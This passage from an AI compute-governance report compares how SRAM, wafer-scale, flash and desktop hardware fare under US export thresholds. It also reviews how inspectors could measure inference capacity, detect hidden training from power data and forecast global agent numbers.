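| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | About 900 | 0.8 TB/s | 512 GB | About 20 GB/s | 1.6 |

### Memory inside the processor

SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes far more silicon per byte, so a GPU has only a little of it and uses it as scratch space. The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), which NVIDIA sells under a licence from the start-up Groq, uses SRAM as its main memory. NVIDIA lists 500 MB per chip, readable at 150 TB per second. Software schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, so the chips rarely wait unexpectedly for data. Each chip also relays traffic for its neighbours, as ServeTheHome explains.

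StorageReview lists one LPU at 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 9,600, or 0.6 times an H200's, if the figure is for dense arithmetic. The LPU's memory bandwidth equals that of 31 H200s if SRAM counts, but is zero if only DRAM counts. Its link speed is nearly three times an H200's, but it would take 282 LPUs to match one H200's memory capacity.

NVIDIA sells LPUs in a rack of 256, called the LPX. TPP greatly overstates how many agents an LPX rack can run. The rack has the same TPP as about 155 H200s, which could run roughly a thousand of the DeepSeek-V3 agents described earlier. But its 128 GB of SRAM is less than the memory of one H200, so it can't hold that model.

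The rack is very fast when the model fits in its memory. StorageReview gives 3,401 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, at a context of 100,000 tokens. That is about four times the speed of the nearest competitor, but far below what the SRAM bandwidth would suggest. If all 256 chips could read for one user at once, they would read the model's 31 GB of 8-bit weights more than a million times per second.

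A likely explanation is that chips holding successive layers work one after another, so each token uses only one chip's bandwidth at a time. That lowers the limit to about 4,800 tokens per second, much closer to the measured speed, though NVIDIA may have divided the model differently.

For larger models, NVIDIA combines LPUs with GPUs. The GPUs process the input and handle attention, which needs memory to store the KV caches, while the LPUs hold and run the other layers, including the experts. The data for each token crosses from GPU to LPU and back in every layer. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would need 122 crossings per token, so at 1,000 tokens per second, each crossing and the calculation after it would have to finish in about 8 microseconds. This arrangement depends on short delays between chips even more than the cases *LIMINAL* modelled do.

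NVIDIA projects up to 35 times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack when serving a 2-trillion-parameter model at 400 tokens per second per user. Holding all of that model's weights in SRAM would take about eight LPX racks at 4 bits per parameter, or sixteen at 8 bits.

Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids some of this division by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM and an advertised speed of 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which assumes sparsity. Even if the dense speed is only a tenth of that, the chip's TPP is about 200,000, more than five times the B200's. Dividing that TPP by the wafer's area of 46,225 square millimetres gives a performance density of only 4.3, compared with 19.4 for the H800.

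Under an interconnect limit, the wafer would count as a weak chip. Its internal network is extremely fast, but US rules exclude links inside a package, and its external links carry less than the A800's 400 GB per second. The external links hardly slow inference, because wafers that hold successive layers exchange only a few kilobytes per token. Holding DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits per parameter would take 16 wafers, with a combined TPP of at least 3.2 million, or five H200s, with a combined TPP of about 79,000.

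### An SRAM chip under US export rules

In August 2026, The Information reported that NVIDIA would begin shipping LPUs to Chinese customers by the end of the year. Its sources said NVIDIA had left the silicon unchanged because it already complied with US export rules, but had rewritten the software so that LPUs could work with processors available in China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*). NVIDIA called the report incorrect and said it had no LPU sales in China and no Chinese version planned (Reuters, *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End*, 2026).

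The claim about export rules seems inconsistent with the published specifications. The LPU's TPP of 9,600 is twice the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence. The LPU is below both limits in the January 2026 policy. One of those limits covers only bandwidth between the chip and DRAM, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, and NVIDIA announced the LPU two months after the policy.

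The TPP limits therefore cover the current LPU, but they might not cover a redesigned one. Decoding for one user takes about two operations per byte of 8-bit weights, and the LPU can perform eight. NVIDIA could cut its arithmetic performance by three-quarters, to a TPP of 2,400, without slowing the weight calculations for a single user. At a TPP just below 1,600, where no licence requirement applies whatever the chip's area, the LPU would still do those calculations at about two-thirds of the speed. Cutting arithmetic performance, as NVIDIA did with the H20, could slow decoding even less on an SRAM chip.

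### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory, so operators can use a different chip for each. NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, in September 2025. Its first design had 128 GB of graphics memory, which is cheaper and slower than HBM.

李 reports in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* that, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, NVIDIA has revived its Rubin CPX chip project, which the market had thought was dead. Production of a new version should start in the first quarter of 2027. Schilling also reports a launch early that year in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*.

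The new CPX would have nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's latest generation, but 168 GB of HBM4 memory compared with the Rubin's 288 GB. Its links would run at less than half the Rubin's speed. A CPX would process the input and send the KV cache over Ethernet to a Rubin GPU, which would generate the output. According to Kuo, NVIDIA recommends one CPX for each Rubin GPU.

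Ethernet is fast enough to transfer an agent's cache. The 8.4 GB cache of a DeepSeek-V3 agent would cross a network carrying 50 GB per second in 0.17 seconds, while eight H200s take about 6 seconds to compute it.

A CPX counts as almost a full Rubin by TPP, 58% of one by capacity, and 28 to 42% of one by link speed. None of these percentages measures how much a CPX would add to a particular site, because that depends on which chips the operator already has.

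Based on the earlier estimates for DeepSeek-V3 coding agents, splitting the work between five H20 servers and one H200 server would increase their throughput by about 12%. An eight-chip H20 server needs about 0.5 seconds to process the new tokens in a typical step (prefill) and 0.4 seconds to write the output (decode), while an H200 server needs 0.08 and 0.10 seconds. If each server did both jobs, the six would complete about 11 steps per second. If the H200 server did all the prefill and the H20 servers did all the decode, they would complete 12.4. Moving caches between the servers would reduce the gain.

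A site's total TPP and bandwidth would therefore still describe its capacity reasonably well, at least for this workload. Limits on individual chips are easier to get around. If a rule covered only chips that exceeded both an arithmetic limit and a bandwidth limit, a buyer could combine fast arithmetic on one chip with fast memory on another without buying any controlled chips.

Zhao and Liu expect operators to go beyond two kinds of chip, with different ratios of arithmetic to memory and different number formats for each phase. They also expect optical links to let processors share memory located elsewhere in the data centre. A chip's specification sheet would then no longer show how much memory the chip could use, because that would depend on the data centre.

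### Flash memory beside the processor

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores far more data than DRAM in the same space. High-bandwidth flash stacks it in the same format as HBM. Oliveira and colleagues give 512 to 1,024 GB per stack, compared with 24 to 36 GB for HBM, at similar bandwidth. But a read takes one or two microseconds to begin, so the chip has to request large blocks of data in advance. Writing is slower than reading and wears flash out, so the designs keep only the model's weights there and leave the KV caches in HBM.

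A hypothetical chip with the B200's processor, 192 GB of HBM and two 512 GB flash stacks could hold DeepSeek-V3 by itself and use its HBM for 22 agents with 120,000 tokens of context each. At 1.6 TB per second per stack, it would take about 108 milliseconds to read the experts those agents need to generate one token each, so each agent would get at most 9 tokens per second. A single agent running alone could get about 86. The flash wouldn't change the chip's TPP, even though an ordinary B200 can't load this model. A rule based on memory capacity alone would count the chip as more than six B200s, which greatly overstates its speed.

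Oliveira and colleagues estimate how much extra hardware operators buy only for its memory. With one request at a time and a target of 20 tokens per second, each of the five mixture-of-experts models they tested needed four to eight B200s to fit, although a single B200 with unlimited memory would have been fast enough. For Llama 405B with 64 simultaneous requests, more memory per chip would not have reduced the number of chips, because the system needed 128 for their bandwidth anyway. Flash would therefore help most with small deployments, where an actor runs a large model for a few agents.

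These results come from simulations, and earlier designs had serious problems. When one earlier design ran mixture-of-experts models, 86 to 96% of the data it fetched from flash was wasted. Repeated reading also disturbs the stored data, and refreshing it could stop the chip for up to 22 minutes. Oliveira and colleagues propose adding a section of flash where the chip can refresh data without interrupting reads.

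Most of those researchers work for Huawei, which US rules cut off from foreign HBM in December 2024. Flash wouldn't replace all the HBM, but it would let a chip with little HBM hold a large model. The 2024 limit on bandwidth density would cover a flash stack of this speed only if officials treated it as HBM. The January 2026 limit, which counts only DRAM, might not cover it either. But in the designs that Oliveira and colleagues describe, data from the flash reaches the processor through the HBM's connection, so a laboratory measuring that connection might count the flash anyway.

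### A large model on a desktop

Some desktop computers have one large memory that the CPU and GPU share. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra processor, launched in 2025, could be bought with 512 GB of shared memory for about $9,500. Its TPP of about 900 is below every US limit. It has 3.6 times the memory capacity of an H200, about a sixth of the memory bandwidth, and an eighteenth of the TPP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 795 GB, doesn't fit on one machine. An owner would have to link two machines or compress the weights to roughly 2 bits per parameter, which would probably reduce the model's quality.

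GLM 5.3, with 744 billion parameters, is easier to fit in memory. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, including scaling factors, its weights take up 418 GB. If the operating system uses 20 GB and each agent needs a cache as large as DeepSeek-V3's, the remaining memory has room for eight agents.

They would be slow. GLM 5.3 uses around 40 billion parameters per token, so with one agent the machine reads about 23 GB of weights and 8 GB of cache to generate each token, which limits it to 26 tokens per second. With eight agents, the limit falls to about 5 tokens per second each, or 39 in total, assuming the model has the same pattern of experts as DeepSeek-V3. Batching helps little because the agents mostly need different experts. These are upper limits, but the $10,000 server with KTransformers described earlier ran DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second, so a similar speed is realistic for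 one agent.

Prefill is worse, because multiplying 120,000 tokens by the weights would take almost six minutes at the GPU's peak of about 28 trillion operations per second, not counting attention. An owner running one agent can avoid most of this delay by keeping the agent's cache in memory.

If a 100-million-token hacking attempt had the same mix of steps as TraceLab's coding sessions, the desktop would spend about three and a half hours generating text and one hour processing new input. Real speeds are lower and running the tools also takes time, so the attempt might run overnight.

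The night's results depend on the model. In the AISI tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind closed models on narrow hacking tasks. The gap is probably wider for long attacks such as The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in this example, never completed that attack. The best open-weight models of late 2026 therefore seem to be roughly half a year behind closed models in hacking, and reducing them to 4 bits may widen the gap.

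Desktops are a poor way to run many agents. Matching the roughly 2,000 tokens per second of the earlier eight-chip H200 server would take about 50 desktops and cost $475,000, slightly more than the average price of the servers that SemiAnalysis traced to China through Indonesia and Malaysia. But a person with one target needs only one desktop, and any rule based on TPP that covered it would also cover a great many ordinary computers.

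### One model across ordinary internet links

A large model can run on machines in different cities, so fast links aren't essential. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Each machine held a block of consecutive layers and had to send only one set of intermediate results per token to the next machine. Each machine also kept the KV cache for its own layers, so the traffic per output token didn't grow with the context.

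The first test used LLaMA-30B, an older model with about 30 billion parameters, on three RTX 5090 gaming GPUs handling 32 requests at a time. In a data centre, communication between the GPUs took 18% of the time. When the GPUs were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, connected over the internet at 331 and 76.5 megabits per second, communication took 57% of the time and each token took about 1.8 times as long.

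Their own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and splits each batch so that GPUs can calculate while earlier results are in transit. On an emulated link of 20 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, it produced 67 tokens per second. That was 1.76 times the output of Petals, an earlier system of this kind, but only about 2 tokens per second for each request.

Speculative decoding often hurt performance because every proposed token adds data that must cross each link. BloomBee turns speculative decoding off when the connection is too slow.

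More memory per machine partly made up for the slow network. When Chen and colleagues moved the KV caches into ordinary server memory, the model fitted on two GPUs instead of three. At 20 megabits per second, output rose by about 22% because the data had fewer links to cross.

The tests used sequences of only 128 tokens, far shorter than an agent's context. With LLaMA-30B, each token requires sending about 13 KB of results over each link. At 20 megabits per second, the 875 new tokens in a typical coding step would take almost 5 seconds to cross a link, and rebuilding a lost cache of 119,000 tokens would take more than ten minutes per link. At 331 megabits per second, those times fall to 0.3 and 38 seconds.

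Large models also have to cross more links, and the delay on each one limits speed even when there is plenty of bandwidth. For one request, the time per token is roughly

T = n × (t + D/S + r)

where n is the number of machines, t the calculation time on each, D the data sent, S the link speed and r the delay. GLM 5.3 at 4.5 bits would need about 16 gaming GPUs with 32 GB each. If each link added 20 milliseconds, the delays alone would limit an agent to 3 tokens per second, far below the limit of 26 for one desktop with enough memory.

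Agents therefore need fast interconnect to run quickly, but a model can run without it. An operator who can accept slow responses could pool GPUs across many sites and keep them busy with many requests. Limits on link speed would do little to stop this, and a quota on chips per data centre would not cover it.

### How common these machines are

Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, reported the start of full production on August 24, 2026. Nebius is the first AI cloud company to buy Groq 3 LPX racks, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*, so few are likely to be in use yet. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA sells them as an optional addition to its GPU racks. A large model can't run on them without the GPUs, so counting GPUs would reveal most sites that use them, though not how fast the agents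 there are.

Cerebras is further along. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, to be delivered in stages through 2028. At about 25 kilowatts per system, that would be about 30,000 wafers, with a combined memory of about 1.3 million GB, only as much as 9,400 H200s have. The wafers could run a limited number of agents very fast, but they would add little memory for agents with long contexts.

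The planned CPX and high-bandwidth flash don't affect today's totals. Desktops and gaming GPUs are common, but only a small share have enough memory for a model like GLM 5.3. HBM chips still make up nearly all of the hardware that matters for estimating how many agents a country or a large company can run. The exceptions matter more for individuals, who could run a capable model without a controlled chip, and for estimates of the fastest agents anyone can run.

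### Counting all memory bandwidth

A rule could close the SRAM gap by adding on-chip bandwidth to the DRAM figure, but this would also raise every GPU's score, because GPUs have SRAM too. By a rough calculation from clock speed, the H200's 132 processor cores can together read about 30 TB per second from their local SRAM, six times its HBM bandwidth. That SRAM holds only about 30 MB, too little to store a useful share of a large model's weights, so the added bandwidth wouldn't indicate how fast the chip runs a model.

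Regulators could instead count SRAM only above a minimum size, or only where the manufacturer's software stores weights in it. Manufacturers could avoid a size limit by designing chips with slightly less SRAM than the minimum, and software is easy to change after export.

A bandwidth total would also make SRAM chips look far more capable than they are. The November 2026 threshold, which allows about 758 H200s, would allow 1,250 LPUs. Together, these would have 51 times as much bandwidth as the H200s but only 625 GB of memory, too little for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. If the limit were the H200s' total bandwidth of 3,640 TB per second, a data centre could have only 24 LPUs. Their combined 12 GB of memory couldn't hold even Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits.

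## What inspectors and cloud providers can observe

A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP and memory bandwidth before the chip ships. Once the chip is deployed, a regulator who wants to know how many agents it runs has to rely on indirect signals. Some indicate the hardware's capacity, and others indicate its use.

| Signal | Who sees it | How accurate it is | Capacity or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Manufacturers, exporters, customs officers | Good at first sale, worse after resale or smuggling | Capacity, on all four measures |
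| Data-centre power | The operator, the electricity supplier, an inspector with a meter | Precise in watts, poor in operations or agents | Some of each |
| Network equipment | Equipment sellers, the operator, visiting inspectors | Good for which chips are linked, poor for what they run | Mostly capacity |
| Provider telemetry | The cloud company | Good for chip-hours, if nobody alters the readings | Use, but not its purpose |
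| Token counts | Whoever runs the serving software | Exact for one service, hard to compare across models | Use |

### From capacity to use

If a sales record lists chips by model, an official can look up all four hardware measures in the chips' specifications. The record doesn't show whether the buyer still has the chips or has switched them on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Servers at known locations could also work out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their messages, since a reply can't travel faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

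Power readings show that chips are busy, but they are a poor guide to how much computing the chips do. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy A100 GPUs used per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. Even if an inspector could confirm the format of the declared work, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. That is a worst-case bound, but in an actual test they hid work equal to 41% of a machine's capacity. With several further checks and assumptions, the bound fell to 5.9%, though one of the checks needs a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet provide.

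The number of agents is even harder to estimate from power draw. Those measurements used matrix multiplication, which does a lot of arithmetic per byte, whereas decode spends much of its energy reading memory. An inspector would also need to know which chips were drawing the power, because in the June benchmark a megawatt supported 24 times as many agents on GB300 racks as on H200s.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power and traffic, mainly for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but each company sees only its own machines, and outsiders can't see machines that an actor owns and runs privately. Access also varies by service, since a company that rents out whole servers knows how busy they are, while one that runs the model for its customers can read their prompts.

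The memory reading in this telemetry can be the same for one agent as for fifty, because serving programs such as vLLM usually reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start.

Counting operations could work better. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but they are meant for debugging and not designed to resist tampering. For a DeepSeek-V3 agent with 120,000 tokens of context, each output token takes about 2.2 trillion operations, regardless of how many agents share the server. Memory traffic per token falls from about 45 GB for a single agent to 19 GB when 54 agents share the weights. Counting operations can therefore track output better than counting bytes, even though peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to decode speed. Prefill makes the count a somewhat less accurate measure of output, because rebuilding a lost cache takes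 many operations and produces no output. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Token counts are the closest match to the inference budgets in the hacking tests, but a single total can mislead because it combines input and output. The earlier hacking attempt used 100 million tokens, of which only about 340,000 were output. Another job with the same total could produce as much output as about 300 such attempts. Operators would therefore have to report output, new input and cached input separately for each model. Someone running downloaded weights on their own servers might have nobody to report to.

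Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Most of those available now are administrative or coarse: billing records, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection and export controls. A treaty between rivals would depend most on secure on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and both still need research. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing the computation that models use after training.

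### Telling training from inference

Many proposals would restrict large training runs but not inference, so researchers have focused on telling the two apart. Inference runs the model forwards to produce an output. Training does the same, then works backwards through the model to calculate corrections and updates the weights, which takes extra energy and changes the pattern of power draw. Four studies from 2026 tested how well an observer can recognise this difference.

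*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around an H200's power cables, so it doesn't rely on the operator's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same type of probe but trains its detector only on permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single power meter for a whole facility.

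| Study | Data | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of classifications correct | 92.2% on average for disguises new to the classifier, 43% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% correct | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
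| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes found, after a median of 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | At least 96% of training runs found | 87% of the best-hidden runs found within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was also more than 99% accurate on GPU models missing from its training data. But it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, which would mean about 300 chips at any moment in a 10,000-chip data centre with an honest operator. The results also depend on the operator being unable to falsify the readings. Ensuring that would take secure hardware, which does not yet exist in a form regulators could rely on.

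The external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access, and probably continuous supervision on site. Much of its accuracy comes from detecting when the chip updates the weights. Memory bandwidth limits this step, so the arithmetic units do little work and the current dips briefly. Disguising training reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a large cluster.

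Kimpson's detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the test model had only 168 million parameters. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings that defined permitted work, the detector flagged every window of prefill, so the current differs between prefill and decode as well as between training and inference. Relying on these recordings is a weakness, because the detector may raise alarms constantly if they omit a permitted activity, and it can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble if the operator corrupts them. A company that often changes its models and serving software would probably need new recordings each time.

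In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together about once a second, and a facility meter that takes at least two readings a second can detect this cycle. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, an honest facility would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows, which lowered the rate to about 0.1% per day. The strongest disguise they found still escaped detection in 13% of runs, but it needed 93% more computing to train a small model to the same quality. Servers that only do prefill, or that process a large batch of similar requests, may have a similar cycle and be mistaken for training. The inference part of the simulation uses the researchers' own model, which they haven't checked against real measurements.

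These studies give false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published work had done so. Ansari also cites a 95% accuracy rate for identifying AI training in cloud data, but in the source, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), that figure is for distinguishing AI workloads that used ten different model architectures.

### When inference is the concern

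An actor running thousands of hacking agents could truthfully declare the work as inference and pass all four tests. None of the studies tried to distinguish harmful inference from harmless inference, and there is little reason to expect the hardware to behave differently when the code in an agent's context belongs to a victim. If a classifier lets an inspector rule out training, though, the inspector can use the remaining chip-hours to calculate an upper limit on how many tokens the site could have produced.

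Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful even for rules about training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts are ordinary inference, with the same decoding, tool calls and KV caches as in deployment. If they took 90% of the computation, a perfect classifier would label 90% of the chip-hours as inference, and only the other 10% might count towards a limit on training computation.

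The weight updates might also come in bursts between long stretches of generation, so a facility meter might miss them if it is used to detect a steady cycle. A probe on each chip could do better, since Kimpson detected training episodes as short as five seconds. But finding an update would only show that the model had changed, and the inspector would still have to work out which inference from the previous week had contributed to it.

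### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between them. Their example uses 128 H100s per pod, enough to serve a large model efficiently.

The idea relies on the fact that training a model across pods takes far more bandwidth than serving it. Training Llama 3.1 405B across several pods in the usual way would require each pod to send and receive a correction for every weight at every step. That is about 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction. To serve the model, a pod needs to receive only about 85 KB of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Better training methods could narrow the gap, so Scher and Thiergart assume a 10,000-fold saving, which cuts training traffic to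 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second, which would make even this more efficient training about 100 times slower.

At that speed, loading the model's weights would take about 75 days. Operators would therefore need a physical switch that opened the fast link perhaps once every 48 hours, monitored by inspectors or cameras. Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration and think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. Ansari is more doubtful, noting that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

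The cap does very little if the danger comes from many separate agents. By the earlier estimates, a pod of 128 H200s could hold 864 DeepSeek-V3 coding agents, more than took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they were hacking, they could together make up to 2,500 attempts a day, each using 100 million tokens. If their traffic matched that of the recorded coding sessions, the pod would receive about 50 KB of new text per second and send about 20 KB, both well below the cap. The agents could also coordinate under the cap, because they exchange messages as text, which needs little bandwidth.

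The cap would affect how operators serve agents, though. If an agent's software sent the whole conversation again at every step, the pod would receive about 6 MB per second, 50 times the limit, so operators would have to keep conversations inside the pod. Agents that work with images or video might also need more bandwidth than the cap allows.

Smaller pods could limit which models an operator can run, and Scher and Thiergart mention pods of four chips for this purpose. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3 needs at 8 bits per parameter. But four B300s have 1,152 GB, enough for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A rule meant to restrict large models would therefore have to limit a pod's total memory rather than its number of chips. It would still allow any number of agents based on smaller models.

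Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the cap would not stop inference that produces training data. Pods could generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning while an unrestricted cluster updated the weights. The new weights could reach the pods only when the fast link was open, so the cap would slow this kind of training without preventing it.

### One simple trigger or several measures

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should be able to halt dangerous training, with the main trigger set in total operations or operations per second. Such limits are objective, governments have used them before, and they apply before a dangerous ability appears. They accept that memory traffic and links between chips affect how much of a cluster's peak speed a developer can use, but they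 consider these measures too complex and variable for the main trigger and would keep them for secondary checks and investigations.

In deployment, the number of operations per byte depends on the model, the batch size and the context length, so a single value written into a rule wouldn't mean the same thing everywhere. Maximum memory bandwidth and capacity are fixed for a given chip. Both are arguably simpler than TPP, which requires finding the number format with the highest score.

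None of these numbers reliably predicts output. In the earlier estimates, H20s produced 1.0 to 3.9 times as much output as H200s at equal TPP, depending on the model and cache format. A limit that suits training can also be very loose for deployment. For example, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a limit of 10^20 operations per second, which equals about 100,000 H200s, enough to run about 675,000 of the DeepSeek-V3 agents.

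Secondary checks can correct a trigger that catches too many sites, but not one that misses some. A site full of H20s apparently counts as zero towards the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so nobody would check its memory. The first trigger therefore needs to be broad, and if one measure is known to miss some sites, the trigger has to include a second.

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both its limits, so slowing a chip's links was enough to escape it. A rule that applies when a chip exceeds either limit closes that gap but covers more harmless products, such as the gaming cards affected in 2025. This imprecision is a serious problem for an export ban but more acceptable for a rule that only requires a data centre to fill in a form.

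Inspectors can also check several signals against one another. A site with 8,000 H200s should draw about 11 megawatts when busy, including servers and cooling. If it draws three megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Rahman and Tajdari similarly argue for monitoring the chip, the cluster and the facility together, because an operator would then have to evade detection at all three levels.

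### The cost in privacy

Rahman and Tajdari consider their method better for privacy because it never reads model weights, training data or code. More detailed physical measurements can reveal sensitive information, however. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used side channels (power draw, magnetic fields and other by-products of computing) to recover the design and weights of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text from a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts. An inspector's probe might therefore record secrets the inspector doesn't need. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one of every 256 measurements. Sampling less often might protect more information, but they didn't test this.

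Monitoring deployment also requires access to more chips than monitoring training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. They note that breaking rules on development would take many compromised chips, while a few would be enough to break rules on deployment. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If only the eight chips in a single server were compromised, the chance would be 0.8%. Inspectors looking for small deployments would therefore have to monitor nearly every chip, and so nearly every customer.

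Monitoring could expose personal data, trade secrets and, for governments, military plans. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. Confidential computing offers a partial solution. The chip runs the work in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read, and issues a signed statement about what ran there. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), customers could use it to prove particular facts about their work without revealing code or data. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the GPU versions didn't yet support work spread over several GPUs, which would rule out most large models.

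Distinguishing an attack from a security test requires examining the content of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe an automated classifier that would check every prompt and response and report only whether each was permitted. They estimate that it would add less than 10% to the cost of inference. It could miss most violations and still be useful, because serious misuse takes many requests. If it had an independent 1% chance of recognising each request in a 650-step hacking attempt, it would catch the attempt more than 99% of the time.

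False alarms would do more damage to privacy. A service that handled 100 million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would send 10,000 innocent requests a day to human reviewers. The classifier could apply a ban on everything related to cybersecurity more easily than a ban on attacks, but the broader ban would also block defenders. The method also requires every request to pass through the classifier, which an inspector can ensure only if the weights can't leave the monitored data centre. Open-weight models don't meet that condition, because their weights are public from the day of release.

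## Forecasting agent numbers from hardware stocks

Forecasters seldom have access to data centres, so they use chip sales to estimate how many agents the world could run. They multiply the number of each chip model sold by one of its specifications, add up the results, and divide the total by what one agent needs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step.

### Adding up memory bandwidth

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold per year. It calls the total a "rough proxy" for the world's capacity to serve AI models, because memory bandwidth limits inference more often than arithmetic does.

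The data cover NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplies estimated shipments of each chip by the bandwidth on its data sheet. The hardest part is separating H100 shipments from H200 shipments, which NVIDIA's accounts combine. The split matters because the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch assumes that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve, which it fits to six public clues. These suggest that H200s made up about 5% of the combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55% by the fourth and 85% in early 2025.

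Under other assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best, the estimate ranges from 68 to 75 million TB per second, and annual growth ranges from 4.0- to 4.5-fold. These ranges are narrow because they cover only part of the uncertainty. Epoch counts chips from the day they ship, although some wait months for a data centre and others have since failed or gone out of use. Epoch also leaves out Groq and Cerebras chips.

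### Is bandwidth growing faster than computing power?

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates by dividing a chip's advertised 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it produced about a third as much output as an H100 in the tests described earlier. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A bandwidth of 70 million TB per second equals that of about 21 million H100s.

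| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total bandwidth of chips shipped since 2022 | 4.1-fold |
| Total computing power since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Agentic inference capacity, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| 8-bit computing power, latest year | 2.6-fold |

The second rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* and the third from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. They differ partly because one is the growth rate of all chips sold so far and the other is the growth rate of new sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in the total must slow towards that rate.

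A forecast of the total hardware stock can be far off within two years if it extrapolates the wrong growth rate, that of annual sales or that of the stock itself. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it reached 15 million H100-equivalents, about 10 million of those were new that year. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would add 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, for a total of roughly 100 million. Extrapolating the stock's 3.3-fold annual growth instead gives 163 million.

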